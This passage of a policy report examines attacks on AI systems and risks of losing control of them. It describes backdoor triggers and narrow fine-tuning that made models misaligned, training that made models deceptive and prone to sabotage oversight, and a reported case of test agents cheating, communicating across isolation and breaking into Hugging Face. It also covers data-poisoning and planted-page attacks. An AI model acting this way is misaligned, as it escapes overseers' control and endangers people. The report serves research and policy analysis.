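The trigger in these experiments was a side effect of the data, but an attacker could choose one. In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a favourite composer (Wagner). A reviewer who read any one of these answers would have seen nothing harmful. Each question asked for the answer in a distinctive format. The 90 made up about 3% of the training examples, and the other 3,000 or so were ordinary. Without the format, the model behaved normally. Dubiński and colleagues report that with the format, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of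 the time and gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 11% of the time.

An attacker with such a trigger could choose when the misconduct starts but not what form it takes, so the takeover is only partial. If the model is a chatbot, its operator can shut it down, and the result is degradation. The result would be a loss of control only if the model could act on other computers and successfully resisted being stopped.

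The main experiments scored written answers, which don't show whether a model that expresses a wish to rule the world can act on that wish. A preliminary test by the OpenAI team is more relevant to loss of control. Models trained to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### A sabotaged training run

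An attacker might try to ruin a rival's model by corrupting its training run, but damage only the part of training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and accept correction. The rival would then own a capable model with damaged safeguards. Nobody would have planned this result, and the attacker might not know about it.

At first, this is degradation. The developer can test the model, retrain it or keep it off every network. Loss of control becomes possible only if the tests miss the damage and the developer then gives the model wide access. Tests of ability may well miss it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model did as well as the original on a standard test of truthfulness and gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when someone wrote that they felt bored on a fishing trip,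 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Schreiber and Goldstein imagine a similar accident without an adversary, in which a defence ministry trains a model to refuse less often and ends up with one that deceives its users. Applying the results of these small experiments to a frontier training run requires an inference. A frontier developer would use much more data, run many more tests, and normally keep earlier versions to fall back on.

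### What agents have done unprompted

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. It also found that the attack grew out of the agents' attempts to cheat the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had reduced safeguards and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks.

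No outside party caused the break-in, so it is evidence of what agents may do unprompted. That an opponent could cause similar behavior is an inference. One reason to take it seriously is that, according to METR, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received impossible tasks by mistake. An opponent who can tamper with an agent's task might be able to make it impossible on purpose. But these agents were taking a hacking test, with weaker safeguards than a deployed product would normally have. An agent that writes supply orders may respond to an impossible task by reporting an error.

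Kempkey and colleagues list the break-in among recent loss-of-control incidents. It fits their definition because the measures meant to confine the agents failed. But OpenAI may still have been able to stop the agents once it knew what they were doing.

### How conflict might weaken control

An induced failure is more dangerous if the victim has already given up some of its means of stopping the system. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that wars, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states, could lead to such a loss. They propose three ways such conflicts might raise the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

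Conflict may lead governments and armed groups to deploy systems too soon. If making a system safer takes time or reduces its performance, a side that fears defeat may accept a less reliable one. Future systems may not have this trade-off between safety and performance. Conflict may also make commanders more cautious, because an unpredictable weapon can harm its own side. Scharre gives the example of the US Army's Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. After the second, the military effectively took it out of use for the rest of the invasion.

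A long war may also lead a state to give AI systems more access and authority. If officials and officers are dead, displaced or overworked, software may take over their work in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. A misaligned system would then have more information and power, with fewer people to overrule it. But AI could also strengthen a weak administration, for instance by improving its records, as long as it supports human decisions instead of replacing them.

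Finally, war may make a loss of control harder to detect and end. Inspectors may lack reliable information from a combat zone, or may be unable to tell whether an AI system caused what they see. Even if they can identify the system as the cause, there may be no one with the legal authority or safe access needed to shut it down. Different sides' AI systems may also interact in ways no one intended. Satellite images and public data could make some of this easier to observe, but they would not help anyone reach the system.

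Kempkey and colleagues do not claim strong support for these hypotheses. They studied links to great-power war, catastrophic terrorism and loss of control, and call the last the most speculative. They set out formal models and judged likelihoods for the first two, but declined to do so for loss of control because it would suggest false precision. All three mechanisms also depend on the assumption that smaller powers or armed groups will obtain AI capable enough to pose the danger.

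None of the mechanisms requires an attack on an AI system, but they could make counter-AI operations more dangerous. An opponent is more likely to turn a brief failure into a lasting one if the victim's agents have wide access and its technicians are at the front. This is also an inference, and the paper contains no example of it.

### Which routes have evidence behind them

Researchers have demonstrated parts of several routes from attack to loss of control, but no experiment or incident described here covers a whole route. Attackers can take over an agent with planted text, or use poisoned data to make an agent run their program. Training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave in many other situations, sometimes only after a cue. In each of these experiments, somebody could still stop the model.

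An induced failure could plausibly become a loss of control in two ways. The jammed drone would only need to be designed to continue without its link and then meet a change of circumstances that its preset limits don't cover, although its battery would soon run out. A hijacked agent could also go beyond what its attacker wanted. Agents have followed planted instructions in tests, and agents at OpenAI have separately gone far beyond their tasks, but there is no evidence of a case in which one led to the other and the operator then failed to stop the agent.

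The remaining routes are speculative. A trigger that turns a trusted agent against every attempt to stop it would require far more persistent and capable misconduct than the experiments on emergent misalignment have produced. A sabotaged training run would also have to get past the developer's tests, and the effects of war on control are still hypotheses. The operator's best protection against the routes that involve software agents is being able to cut off an agent's access quickly and without its cooperation. Doing this with the drone requires a working link, which the opponent attacks.

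## Telling an attack from a malfunction in a crisis

An operator who has stopped a failing AI system still needs to know why it failed. Engineers can correct a faulty update, but if a rival state caused the failure, a larger attack may follow, and the government may have only hours to decide what to do.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

After an ordinary computer break-in, investigators can look for stolen passwords, malicious files and connections to unfamiliar machines. Many counter-AI operations leave none of these. In the hypothetical convoy example, the opponent painted trucks without ever touching the army's computers, and the army can't inspect the trucks. Planted text is stronger evidence of an attack, because hidden orders to an AI agent rarely get into a document by accident. But investigators have to find the orders among everything the agent has read, and the orders don't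 show who wrote them.

Engineers can rerun the failed system on the same input. If the error recurs, they know the input causes it, but not whether anyone designed the input to do so, because natural and altered inputs can expose the same weakness. Looking inside the model seldom settles the question, because its answer comes from calculations with millions or billions of numbers, with no readable explanation attached.

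Ordinary errors also help hide an attack. Suppose a program checks 1,000 vehicles a day and misses 2%, or 20. If an opponent causes one more miss, an investigator who picks one of the 21 at random has about a 5% chance of picking the one the opponent caused.

A more reliable system gives less cover, but its failures look more suspicious. Suppose that on any given day a warning system has a 1% chance of breaking down by accident and a 0.1% chance of breaking down because of an attack. If it breaks down, the probability that an attack was the cause is

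0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 0.09, or 9%

If engineers then reduce accidental breakdowns to 0.1% a day, this probability rises to 50%, even though attacks are no more frequent than before.

In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Kunertova (2026) expects attacks to become harder to tell from malfunctions as systems grow more complex. Complex systems have "normal accidents", which arise from unforeseen interactions between their parts. Foreign interference can be hard to distinguish from such an accident, so an attacker can plausibly deny responsibility.

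The list of suspects may also be long. According to the European Leadership Network, attacking an AI system often takes less expertise and fewer resources than designing and training one. A state or armed group with no advanced AI of its own could therefore be responsible.

Investigators with weeks to work might search the training data, compare the system's output with data from other sensors and question suppliers, but leaders in a crisis may not have that long. Geist and Lohn (2018) warned in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that AI brings vulnerabilities that are difficult to detect in real time, while governments are likely to give it a growing role in decisions about war.

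### A false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that an AI error had nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the US war with Iran. CNN cited four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

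Commanders treated the report as accurate. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, boarding teams were preparing and military aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued on its voyage.

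CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* says it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one anonymous source. A boarding would very probably have caused a diplomatic crisis, but fighting would have required further decisions in Washington and Beijing.

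The chatbot only answered a question, and officials were able to stop the operation, so the case was not a loss of control. The danger came from people trusting a false answer, which the standard format made more likely because it didn't show readers that a chatbot had supplied the main finding. Officials had to find out that AI was involved before they could ask why it had failed. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that US forces have no common guidelines for catching them.

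No adversary was involved, as far as anyone has reported. The chatbot made the mistake unaided.

### If a third state had planted the data

Now suppose a third state causes the error on purpose, hoping to draw the United States and China into a confrontation. It publishes a fake supplier's web page that describes an item on the ship's manifest as a part for nuclear weapons. The chatbot finds the page, combines it with genuine intercepted signals and gives the same wrong answer.

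The analyst's report would look the same in both cases, but a hurried check might turn out differently. In the real case, the officials could presumably see that the underlying intelligence did not support the chatbot's answer. In the invented case, the fake page supports the answer, so officials who looked up the source could become more confident in a false claim.

If officials caught the error, they might well blame the chatbot, because chatbots are known to make things up sometimes. They would then record the attack as a malfunction, and the third state could try again. If they recognised the page as a forgery, they would still have to work out who made it. They might suspect Iran, which was at war with the United States, and another state could count on that suspicion.

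China would have faced its own attribution problem if US forces had boarded the ship. Its government might have known that the cargo was harmless, but it would not have had access to the analyst's conversation with the chatbot. If US officials had explained that software had made a mistake, China could easily have taken this as an excuse for a deliberate provocation.

The third state could not rely on this plan. It would have to guess which ship an analyst would ask about, get its page about that ship into the material the chatbot searched, and hope that the secret signals didn't contradict the page. Planting pages about hundreds of ships would improve its chances but also make discovery more likely.

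### How starting beliefs affect the verdict

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose two rival states both use a commercial AI service to track ships. During a stand-off at sea, the service begins to show a line of nonexistent warships along the disputed border. Experts in both countries agree that an attack would produce such a pattern 80% of the time, and that a malfunction would produce it 20% of the time.

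The governments differ only in what they believed before they saw the pattern. Write a for the probability that a government gave to an attack at that point, which statisticians call its prior. After seeing the pattern, it should put the probability at

0.8 × a / (0.8 × a + 0.2 × (1 − a))

A trusting government with a prior of 10% arrives at 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, and still thinks a malfunction is more likely. A wary government with a prior of 30% arrives at 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%, and now thinks an attack is more likely. The gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 32, although neither made an error in reasoning.

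Other evidence would have different effects:

| What the governments learn | Trusting government (prior 10%) | Wary government (prior 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| One clue, 80% likely under attack and 20% under malfunction | 31% | 63% |
| Two independent clues of that strength | 64% | 87% |
| One weak clue, 50% likely under attack and 40% under malfunction | 12% | 35% |
| The rival's denial, equally likely either way | 10% | 30% |

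Strong evidence brings the governments closer to agreement about the cause, but the clues have to be independent. Two analysts who study the same log file have only one clue between them. A skilled attacker will also try to cause a failure that looks ordinary, which leaves only weak clues, so each government acts mostly on what it already believed. A denial doesn't help in this example because a rival would deny the attack whether or not it was guilty.

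How sure a government needs to be before it retaliates depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let R be the cost of retaliating when the cause was a malfunction, and W the cost of waiting when the attack was real. If p is the probability of an attack, retaliating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R and waiting has an expected cost of p × W. Retaliation looks cheaper when

p > R / (R + W)

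If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and only the wary government retaliates. If both governments think that wrongly waiting would be four times as bad as wrongly retaliating, perhaps because the next attack could destroy their missiles, the threshold falls to 20%, and the trusting government retaliates too. Real governments have other choices, such as switching to another source of information or moving forces out of danger, but these take time as well.

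A crisis can thus both lower the threshold and raise the prior. Some increase in the prior is reasonable, since an attacker can time a failure to coincide with a crisis, but fear may raise it too much. James Johnson, who studies nuclear strategy, argued in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, that leaders in a crisis tend to assume the worst about their rival. They are then less likely to investigate an attack carefully before blaming someone for it.

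### How doubt about AI affects relations between states

On 29 September 2026, RAND published *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a study that the British foreign ministry commissioned from RAND Europe. Most research on AI and strategic stability focuses on AI systems that work, but this study examines what happens when someone disrupts them or denies their use. It analyses five scenarios and presents findings about credibility, the balance between attack and defence, ambiguity, non-state actors and nuclear command.

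RAND concluded that real or perceived vulnerabilities in AI systems weaken other countries' faith in British defence. Even a rumour could make allies and opponents doubt the systems behind a British promise of help. Allies may then make their own arrangements, and opponents may take more risks.

The researchers also found that attacks on AI may favour the side that strikes first. When attacking is easier than defending, each state has a reason to strike before its rival does. The finding is tentative, and the evidence on whether such attacks are feasible is mixed. The European Leadership Network supports the finding, noting that protecting an AI system against failures often reduces its performance. But Zhang and colleagues found that many attacks meant to hide objects were impractical.

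The finding on ambiguity matches the Bayesian example. AI models are fragile enough to fail on their own, so a victim may struggle to tell a malfunction from an attack, which can lead to miscalculation and mistrust. As attack tools spread to non-state actors, identifying the culprit becomes even harder. The wary government in the example might be right that someone attacked the ship-tracking service but wrong to blame its rival.

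Scenarios can show ways a crisis might develop, but not how likely each one is. The study's main contribution is to treat attacks on AI as a danger to relations between states as well as a technical problem. Its recommendations include red lines and channels for communicating with rivals.

### When conventional and nuclear command overlap

RAND also warns that someone who attacks a state's conventional forces may accidentally hit its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. States often use the same satellites, radars and data links for both nuclear and conventional operations. Specialists call the two kinds of command "entangled" when they share equipment in this way.

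Suppose a satellite detects the heat of missile launches and an AI program sorts its data. In a conventional war, an opponent deceives the program so that its own short-range missiles will get through. But the program also helps to warn of nuclear attack, so when the victim notices that its warning has become unreliable, it has to consider whether the opponent is preparing a nuclear strike. The opponent may not know that the program was also used for nuclear warning.

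AI may increase this overlap by spreading the use of shared software and services. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a companion study on non-nuclear command and control, points out that civilians own much of the computing and communications infrastructure that armed forces now use. Someone who attacks a commercial data centre for money could therefore unintentionally disrupt a military system.

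AI can affect nuclear decisions even if no state builds it into nuclear weapons systems. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warned that non-nuclear military AI may leave less time for decisions, and that recommendations nobody can explain may bias a leader towards acting. An adversary could exploit this bias, because a leader who can't see the reasons for a recommendation will find it hard to notice that the adversary supplied them.

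Governments have so far concentrated on keeping humans in control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons, a principle China and the United States affirmed in 2024 (SIPRI, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* welcomes this emerging consensus but argues that it overshadows a harder problem, which is that AI throughout NC3 and the systems around it may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. Even if humans make every decision, they can give the wrong order because they are misinformed about events.

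### A third party that wants a war

Cold War strategists worried that a small nuclear power might deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They called this a catalytic nuclear war. *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021) argues that digital technology has made the idea more plausible. A third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon if it can convince one nuclear power that another is about to attack.

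His example of a near miss involved no AI. In 2016, a news site published a false report that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too, and Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious. The case also suggests a limit to the comparison. Israel could defuse the invented threat by disowning it, but a state that denies a covert attack doesn't undo the attack.

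Johnson described three fictional routes to war. In one, an outsider secretly attacks two states at once so that each blames the other. In another, someone floods social media and open mapping sites during a crisis with false satellite images of nuclear missile launchers on the move, and the rival strikes first. In the third, hired hackers feed a forged video of generals plotting an attack into the victim's AI-supported intelligence system.

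The Bayesian example can be extended to show what such an outsider would gain. The wary government puts the probability of an attack at 63%. If it thinks that 70% of such attacks would come from its rival and 30% from others, the probability that its rival is responsible is

0.63 × 0.7 ≈ 0.44, or 44%

This is below the 50% threshold. Suppose an outsider then plants clues that point to the rival, and the government raises its figure from 70% to 95%. The result is now 60%, which is above the threshold. The outsider has changed the decision without making an attack seem any more likely.

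Johnson acknowledged that these stories could end differently if investigators traced a forgery in time or the accused state reassured its rival through private channels. He also thought an attack on early-warning satellites and radars would probably be beyond less sophisticated groups, though AI may make it easier. No catalytic nuclear war has occurred. An outsider that started one would risk retaliation if either side discovered its role, and the fallout could reach its own population.

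### Which nuclear AI system the attacker deceives

Geist and Lohn did not think deceiving AI always makes nuclear war more likely. Their paper drew on three workshops that RAND held in 2017 with experts on nuclear security and AI. Geist and Lohn sorted the experts' views into three groups. "Complacents" doubted that AI would do the difficult tasks well enough to matter, "Alarmists" wanted it kept away from nuclear decisions, and "Subversionists" focused on an opponent's ability to trick it.

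Their main example of a stabilising deception concerned mobile missiles. Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on vehicles so that an enemy can't find and destroy them all at once. AI that analysed images and other data well enough might find them. A state that feared this could launch its missiles early rather than lose them. That fear might be excessive, since a launcher can drive away while a weapon is in flight. RAND calculated that even with a flight time of ten minutes, an attacker would need three large warheads to be confident of destroying one launcher.

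A missile owner that believes it can fool the opponent's tracking program has less reason to launch early. Some AI researchers at the workshops expected such deception to remain possible because most learning systems are vulnerable to it. But if the owner keeps its method secret, the opponent may still trust the program and attack, and if the owner reveals the method, the opponent can look for a way to defeat it.

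Geist and Lohn imagined the opposite case, in which a state thinks it has found a pattern of missile launches that its rival's early-warning AI would classify as safe. That state might be tempted to strike first, even if it were wrong about the AI.

An opponent could prepare such a trick without breaking into anything. Geist and Lohn pointed out that a state can deliberately behave in ways that set a false precedent in the data a rival's AI learns from. For example, it might hold the same harmless missile exercise every spring until the AI treats it as routine. Investigators would find only accurate records of real exercises.

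Whether a warning system raises a false alarm or misses a real attack can offer a clue to the cause of the error. In 1983, a malfunction caused the Soviet early-warning system to report a nonexistent US attack. The United States would have had little reason to cause such an alarm, since it would have been the target of any retaliation. A false alarm therefore suggests an accident or a third party, while a failure to detect real missiles suggests interference by the state that launched them. This reasoning is weaker for limited false alarms, which a rival might cause to make operators distrust their equipment.

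Geist and Lohn also reported that Russia and China appeared to think the United States wanted to use AI to threaten their nuclear forces. Because of such suspicions, both countries would enter a crisis already thinking that an AI failure was likely to be an attack. Chinese experts still worry that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence and intensify escalation, according to SIPRI's 2026 review of Chinese technical journals.

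### Why attacks on AI may not destabilise

Writing in IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks expects opponents to attack military AI, but he is optimistic in one respect because most tricks that fool an image classifier have no effect on people. A program may label a turtle as a rifle after someone changes a few pixels, but a person still sees a turtle. People working alongside the system can notice that something is wrong and correct it, so the attack need not lead to a crisis.

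Danks makes an exception for AI that processes intelligence and surveillance data. People can't look at everything that sensors collect, so the software selects what reaches them. Requiring it to show its evidence would help, but might limit which models can be used, and so how well the system performs. Some sensors also analyse data on the spot and may not keep the original image, which leaves nothing for a person to check. Even if the evidence is available, there may be no time to look at it.

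The ship case fits both Danks's argument and his exception. People caught the error, but only after an analyst and several commanders had accepted it. The argument also applies less well to text than to pictures. A person can tell a turtle from a rifle at a glance, but a forged cargo record could fool an experienced analyst as easily as it could fool a chatbot.

Kunertova offers a different reason for optimism. She concluded that military AI does not create new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, though the consequences grow as armed forces come to depend on AI. Her study combined a review of published material, interviews, a closed workshop in Washington and future scenarios, in partnership with NATO's chief scientist. The experts she consulted thought an opponent would most likely blind sensors, spread misleading data, cut undersea cables or spy on suppliers. They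 considered people the most vulnerable part of an AI system and computing power the least.

If the vulnerabilities are familiar, governments have some experience with not knowing whether a failure was an attack or an accident. When an undersea cable breaks, for instance, saboteurs may have cut it, or a careless crew may have dragged an anchor across it. States have investigated many such breaks without going to war over them.

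Workshop participants also ranked seven possible responses to an imagined attack on the Baltic region by large numbers of AI-enabled drones. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare (signal jamming or deception). Physical strikes, cyberattacks, and lasers or microwave weapons came next, while economic sanctions seemed too slow for an immediate response. Participants judged a nuclear explosion designed to disable electronics the least likely and most escalatory response, and agreed that it would be unacceptable over NATO territory.

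The ranking covers responses to an attack made with AI, so it doesn't show how a government would respond to an attack on its own AI. But some of the responses, such as deceiving the drones' sensors, are counter-AI operations, and the participants did not regard electronic warfare as a large step towards war. They thought escalation depended on the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties. By that standard, a corrupted database that kills nobody would be unlikely to start a war. However, the participants knew from the start that they were responding to an attack, so the exercise did not test what they would do about a failure of unknown cause.

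Ambiguity can help a government that wants to avoid war. If nobody can prove an attack, its leaders can publicly accept that a system malfunctioned, and they face less pressure at home to retaliate. Kunertova cites research in which cyberattacks restrained escalation and sometimes eased a crisis. Accepting the malfunction explanation is less attractive if leaders expect a second attack that would destroy their ability to respond.

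Given the findings of Zhang and colleagues, a government has reason to start with a low prior for attacks that hide objects from image recognition. With a prior of 2%, the 80-to-20 clue in the Bayesian example raises the probability of an attack to only about 8%. A low prior is harder to justify for attacks on an agent that reads foreign documents, because an opponent can easily reach the agent.

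The danger may also shrink with experience. Participants in Geist and Lohn's workshops agreed that the riskiest period comes just after AI gains a new ability, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. If that period falls in peacetime, users have time to learn a system's limits before they have to rely on it. The US military has had less opportunity to do this, because the number of Maven users doubled in 2026 while the country was fighting Iran.

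## Whether states should sabotage their rivals' AI

Governments that know how fragile AI systems are may want to exploit that weakness in their rivals' systems as well as guard against it in their own. Some military writers recommend attacking an opponent's AI to gain an advantage in war. Others think the threat of sabotage could stop any country from using AI to dominate the rest.

### Proposals for attack

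Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should secretly poison the data used to train its rivals' military AI. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US Military Academy, published the article on its website. Conti would rely on Title 50 of the US Code, which covers covert action, meaning operations abroad in which the government hides its role. The president must authorise such operations in a formal finding and notify Congress.

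Conti argues for poisoning because it is fairly cheap to do and expensive for the victim to detect and repair. It can also begin in peacetime, so that an opponent's drones already misidentify US vehicles when a war starts. He considers a recruited insider, such as an engineer on the rival's project, the most effective route but the riskiest. An opponent that merely suspects tampering may stop trusting its targeting software and go back to slower human decisions.

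Conti writes that corrupted data would not "ensure misidentification" but may make it more likely. He expects rivals to try the same thing, and considers the United States particularly vulnerable because its armed forces use open-source, commercial and foreign data. If a rival's poisoned system killed civilians, the rival might blame Washington. He thinks oversight and careful targeting make these risks acceptable.

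Chuck de Caro, a former information-warfare researcher for the Pentagon, has proposed in the defence news outlet C4ISRNET that the US adopt a doctrine of AI countermeasures against China. He would pollute the data that language models use, look for design flaws caused by how the Chinese military is organised, exploit its leaders' biases, and damage computing hardware, for instance with microwave weapons. He models the data pollution on chaff, the foil strips that Allied aircraft dropped in the Second World War to fill German radar screens with false echoes. For example, a new fighter could share a celebrity's name, so that anyone searching for the aircraft would find pictures of the celebrity.

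De Caro gives examples of confused web searches, but no test on a language model. A language model can use the surrounding words to tell an aircraft from a celebrity, so the trick may work less well on it than on a keyword search. He bases his belief that Chinese military programmers make exploitable mistakes on an analogy with the failed launch of a Google image generator in 2024.

China's armed forces have a broader concept, "systems destruction warfare", that would cover attacks on a rival's AI. It aims to disable an enemy's decision-making networks before and during a conflict, and Small Wars Journal (2026) describes it as the strategy of the Cyberspace Force that China formed in April 2024. The article describes Chinese research into attacks on AI as "plausibly underway", an inference from the state's links between the military and civilian laboratories and technology firms. It cites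 no plan to attack a particular AI system.

Chinese military writers may also define the target broadly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes a study of how these writers discussed AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. They treated the company's abilities as an extension of US state power. A planner who thinks this way may not regard a commercial AI developer as a civilian bystander.

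The Chinese side has worries as well as ambitions. Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025), in *Deterring or Spiralling?*, reviewed Western and Chinese literature on how new technologies affect nuclear stability, including their use to disrupt command and control. They found concern on both sides, perhaps enough to support risk-reduction measures.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage can keep the peace. It uses "superintelligence" in the older sense of AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, not for the ordinary systems that US agencies now call "super intelligence". A state that built and controlled such an AI could overpower every other state, and if it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Either prospect gives its rivals a reason to disable the project.

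*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. The paper's main concern is AI that carries out AI research without humans. Its example is an artificial researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. According to the paper, a state pursuing this at full speed would probably lose control of the AI.

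Their ladder of measures runs from spying to war:

| Step | What a state does | What the rival is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Learns what the rival is building and where | Nothing, if it works |
| Covert sabotage | Tampers with data, models or chip production, often through insiders | A disappointing result that looks like bad luck |
| Overt cyberattack | Disrupts a data centre's cooling or power | An attack |
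| Physical attack | Strikes data centres | An act of war |
| Broader hostilities | Threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI | A general conflict |

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could not protect a project against all of this. Missiles can destroy a data centre above ground. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. They conclude that a government should expect its rivals to stop any bid for dominance, and so should not make one.

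To keep the arrangement stable, states would have to make their readiness to sabotage widely known and explain which acts belong to which step. They would build large data centres far from cities and accept inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services. They would also agree not to fortify their projects, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise concludes that each side would need to see the other's projects clearly enough and be able to sabotage them.

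### Objections and replies

Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, criticised the plan in a commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr summarised their objections and proposed an alternative in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also argues that it may encourage racing, because a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks could then prevent the attack.

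Mazarr's objection about timing is harder to answer. There is no obvious point at which a rival's project becomes dangerous enough to justify an attack, and intelligence about it is unlikely to be reliable. He expects each side to watch the other with near-paranoia. A simple calculation shows why this could be dangerous. Suppose a government reviews its rival's progress every month and has a 2% chance each time of wrongly concluding that the rival has crossed the line. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in five years is

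1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70, or 70%

With two governments watching each other, the chance of a false alarm rises to 91%. A false alarm might not lead to an attack, but under MAIM it gives leaders a reason to consider one.

In a 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja claimed, according to Patell and Guest, that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). If so, no promise of restraint can replace the threat of sabotage. Patell and Guest object that this ignores steps a state could take to earn trust, though they concede that such steps may not be enough. A state with overwhelming power would have much to gain from breaking its word, and its leaders or their aims might change. But a rival that is unsure whether superintelligence would bring dominance may need less reassurance.

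The original paper partly addresses credibility by arguing that physical strikes are probably unnecessary, since cyberattacks could do enough damage. This is plausible if a project depends on a few large sites or on software its sites share, but less so if it is spread over many independent sites. Inspections could provide better evidence than spying, but inspectors would still need an agreed limit to check against.

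Much of the dispute is about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, with progress in some fields far ahead of others and years of work to turn discoveries into power. No state could then gain a monopoly at a single moment, so a preventive attack would achieve little. His case would be weaker if AI research suddenly sped up tenfold. He reports that Chinese experts, for now, mostly see the competition as gradual too.

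He also disputes the comparison with nuclear deterrence. The threat of mutual destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. He proposes instead that states promise not to attack each other's AI, and that they disperse and harden their systems so that an attack would fail. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over efforts to slow AI progress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

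Better security would make MAIM harder to sustain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to guard their models against theft by terrorists. But that security would hinder foreign intelligence services too, so their plan needs security that stops terrorists but still lets those services in.

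### What sabotage has to achieve

An act of sabotage makes the attacker safer only if four conditions hold:

1. The attacker can predict its effect.
2. It weakens the system without making it erratic.
3. The rival responds by slowing down.
4. Discovery does not lead to escalation.

If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold only 41% of the time.

The effects of crude attacks are the easiest to predict. An attacker who cuts the power to a rival's data centre for a month can expect to delay the rival's training by about a month, unless the rival has spare capacity elsewhere. The effects of corrupting training data are far less predictable. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs have uncertain outcomes even without interference, which helps to hide sabotage. But the same uncertainty prevents the saboteur from knowing what the sabotage did.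 If the finished model is mediocre, the corrupted data may be the reason, or the project may have been heading for failure anyway.

Whether a damaged system becomes weak or erratic depends partly on how much it can do. An image classifier that overlooks US trucks is only weaker in one respect, while an air defence system that fires at the wrong aircraft is erratic and could hit anyone. Conti counts "misfires" among the benefits of poisoning, although he also wants triggers that work only in narrowly defined military situations. He thinks an opponent might keep using a compromised system if it still destroyed things. In a general-purpose model, even a narrow trigger may not contain the damage, because emergent misalignment could leave the rival with a capable model whose safeguards no longer work.

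The historical evidence on whether sabotage slows a rival is mixed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists three precedents, all against nuclear programmes: US-Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and US cyber sabotage of North Korea's. North Korea still built nuclear weapons. Germany never did, but de Caro attributes this to Hitler's hostility to "Jewish physics", which limited what German scientists could pursue.

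A rival can also make up lost time by taking risks. Suppose its project needs ten months to train a model and four months to test its safety, and sabotage sets the project back three months. The rival can accept the delay and finish in month 17, or cut testing to one month and still finish in month 14 as planned. If it cuts testing, the saboteur has gained no time and faces a less tested system. Patell and Guest warn that fear of US dominance could push other governments towards reckless development.

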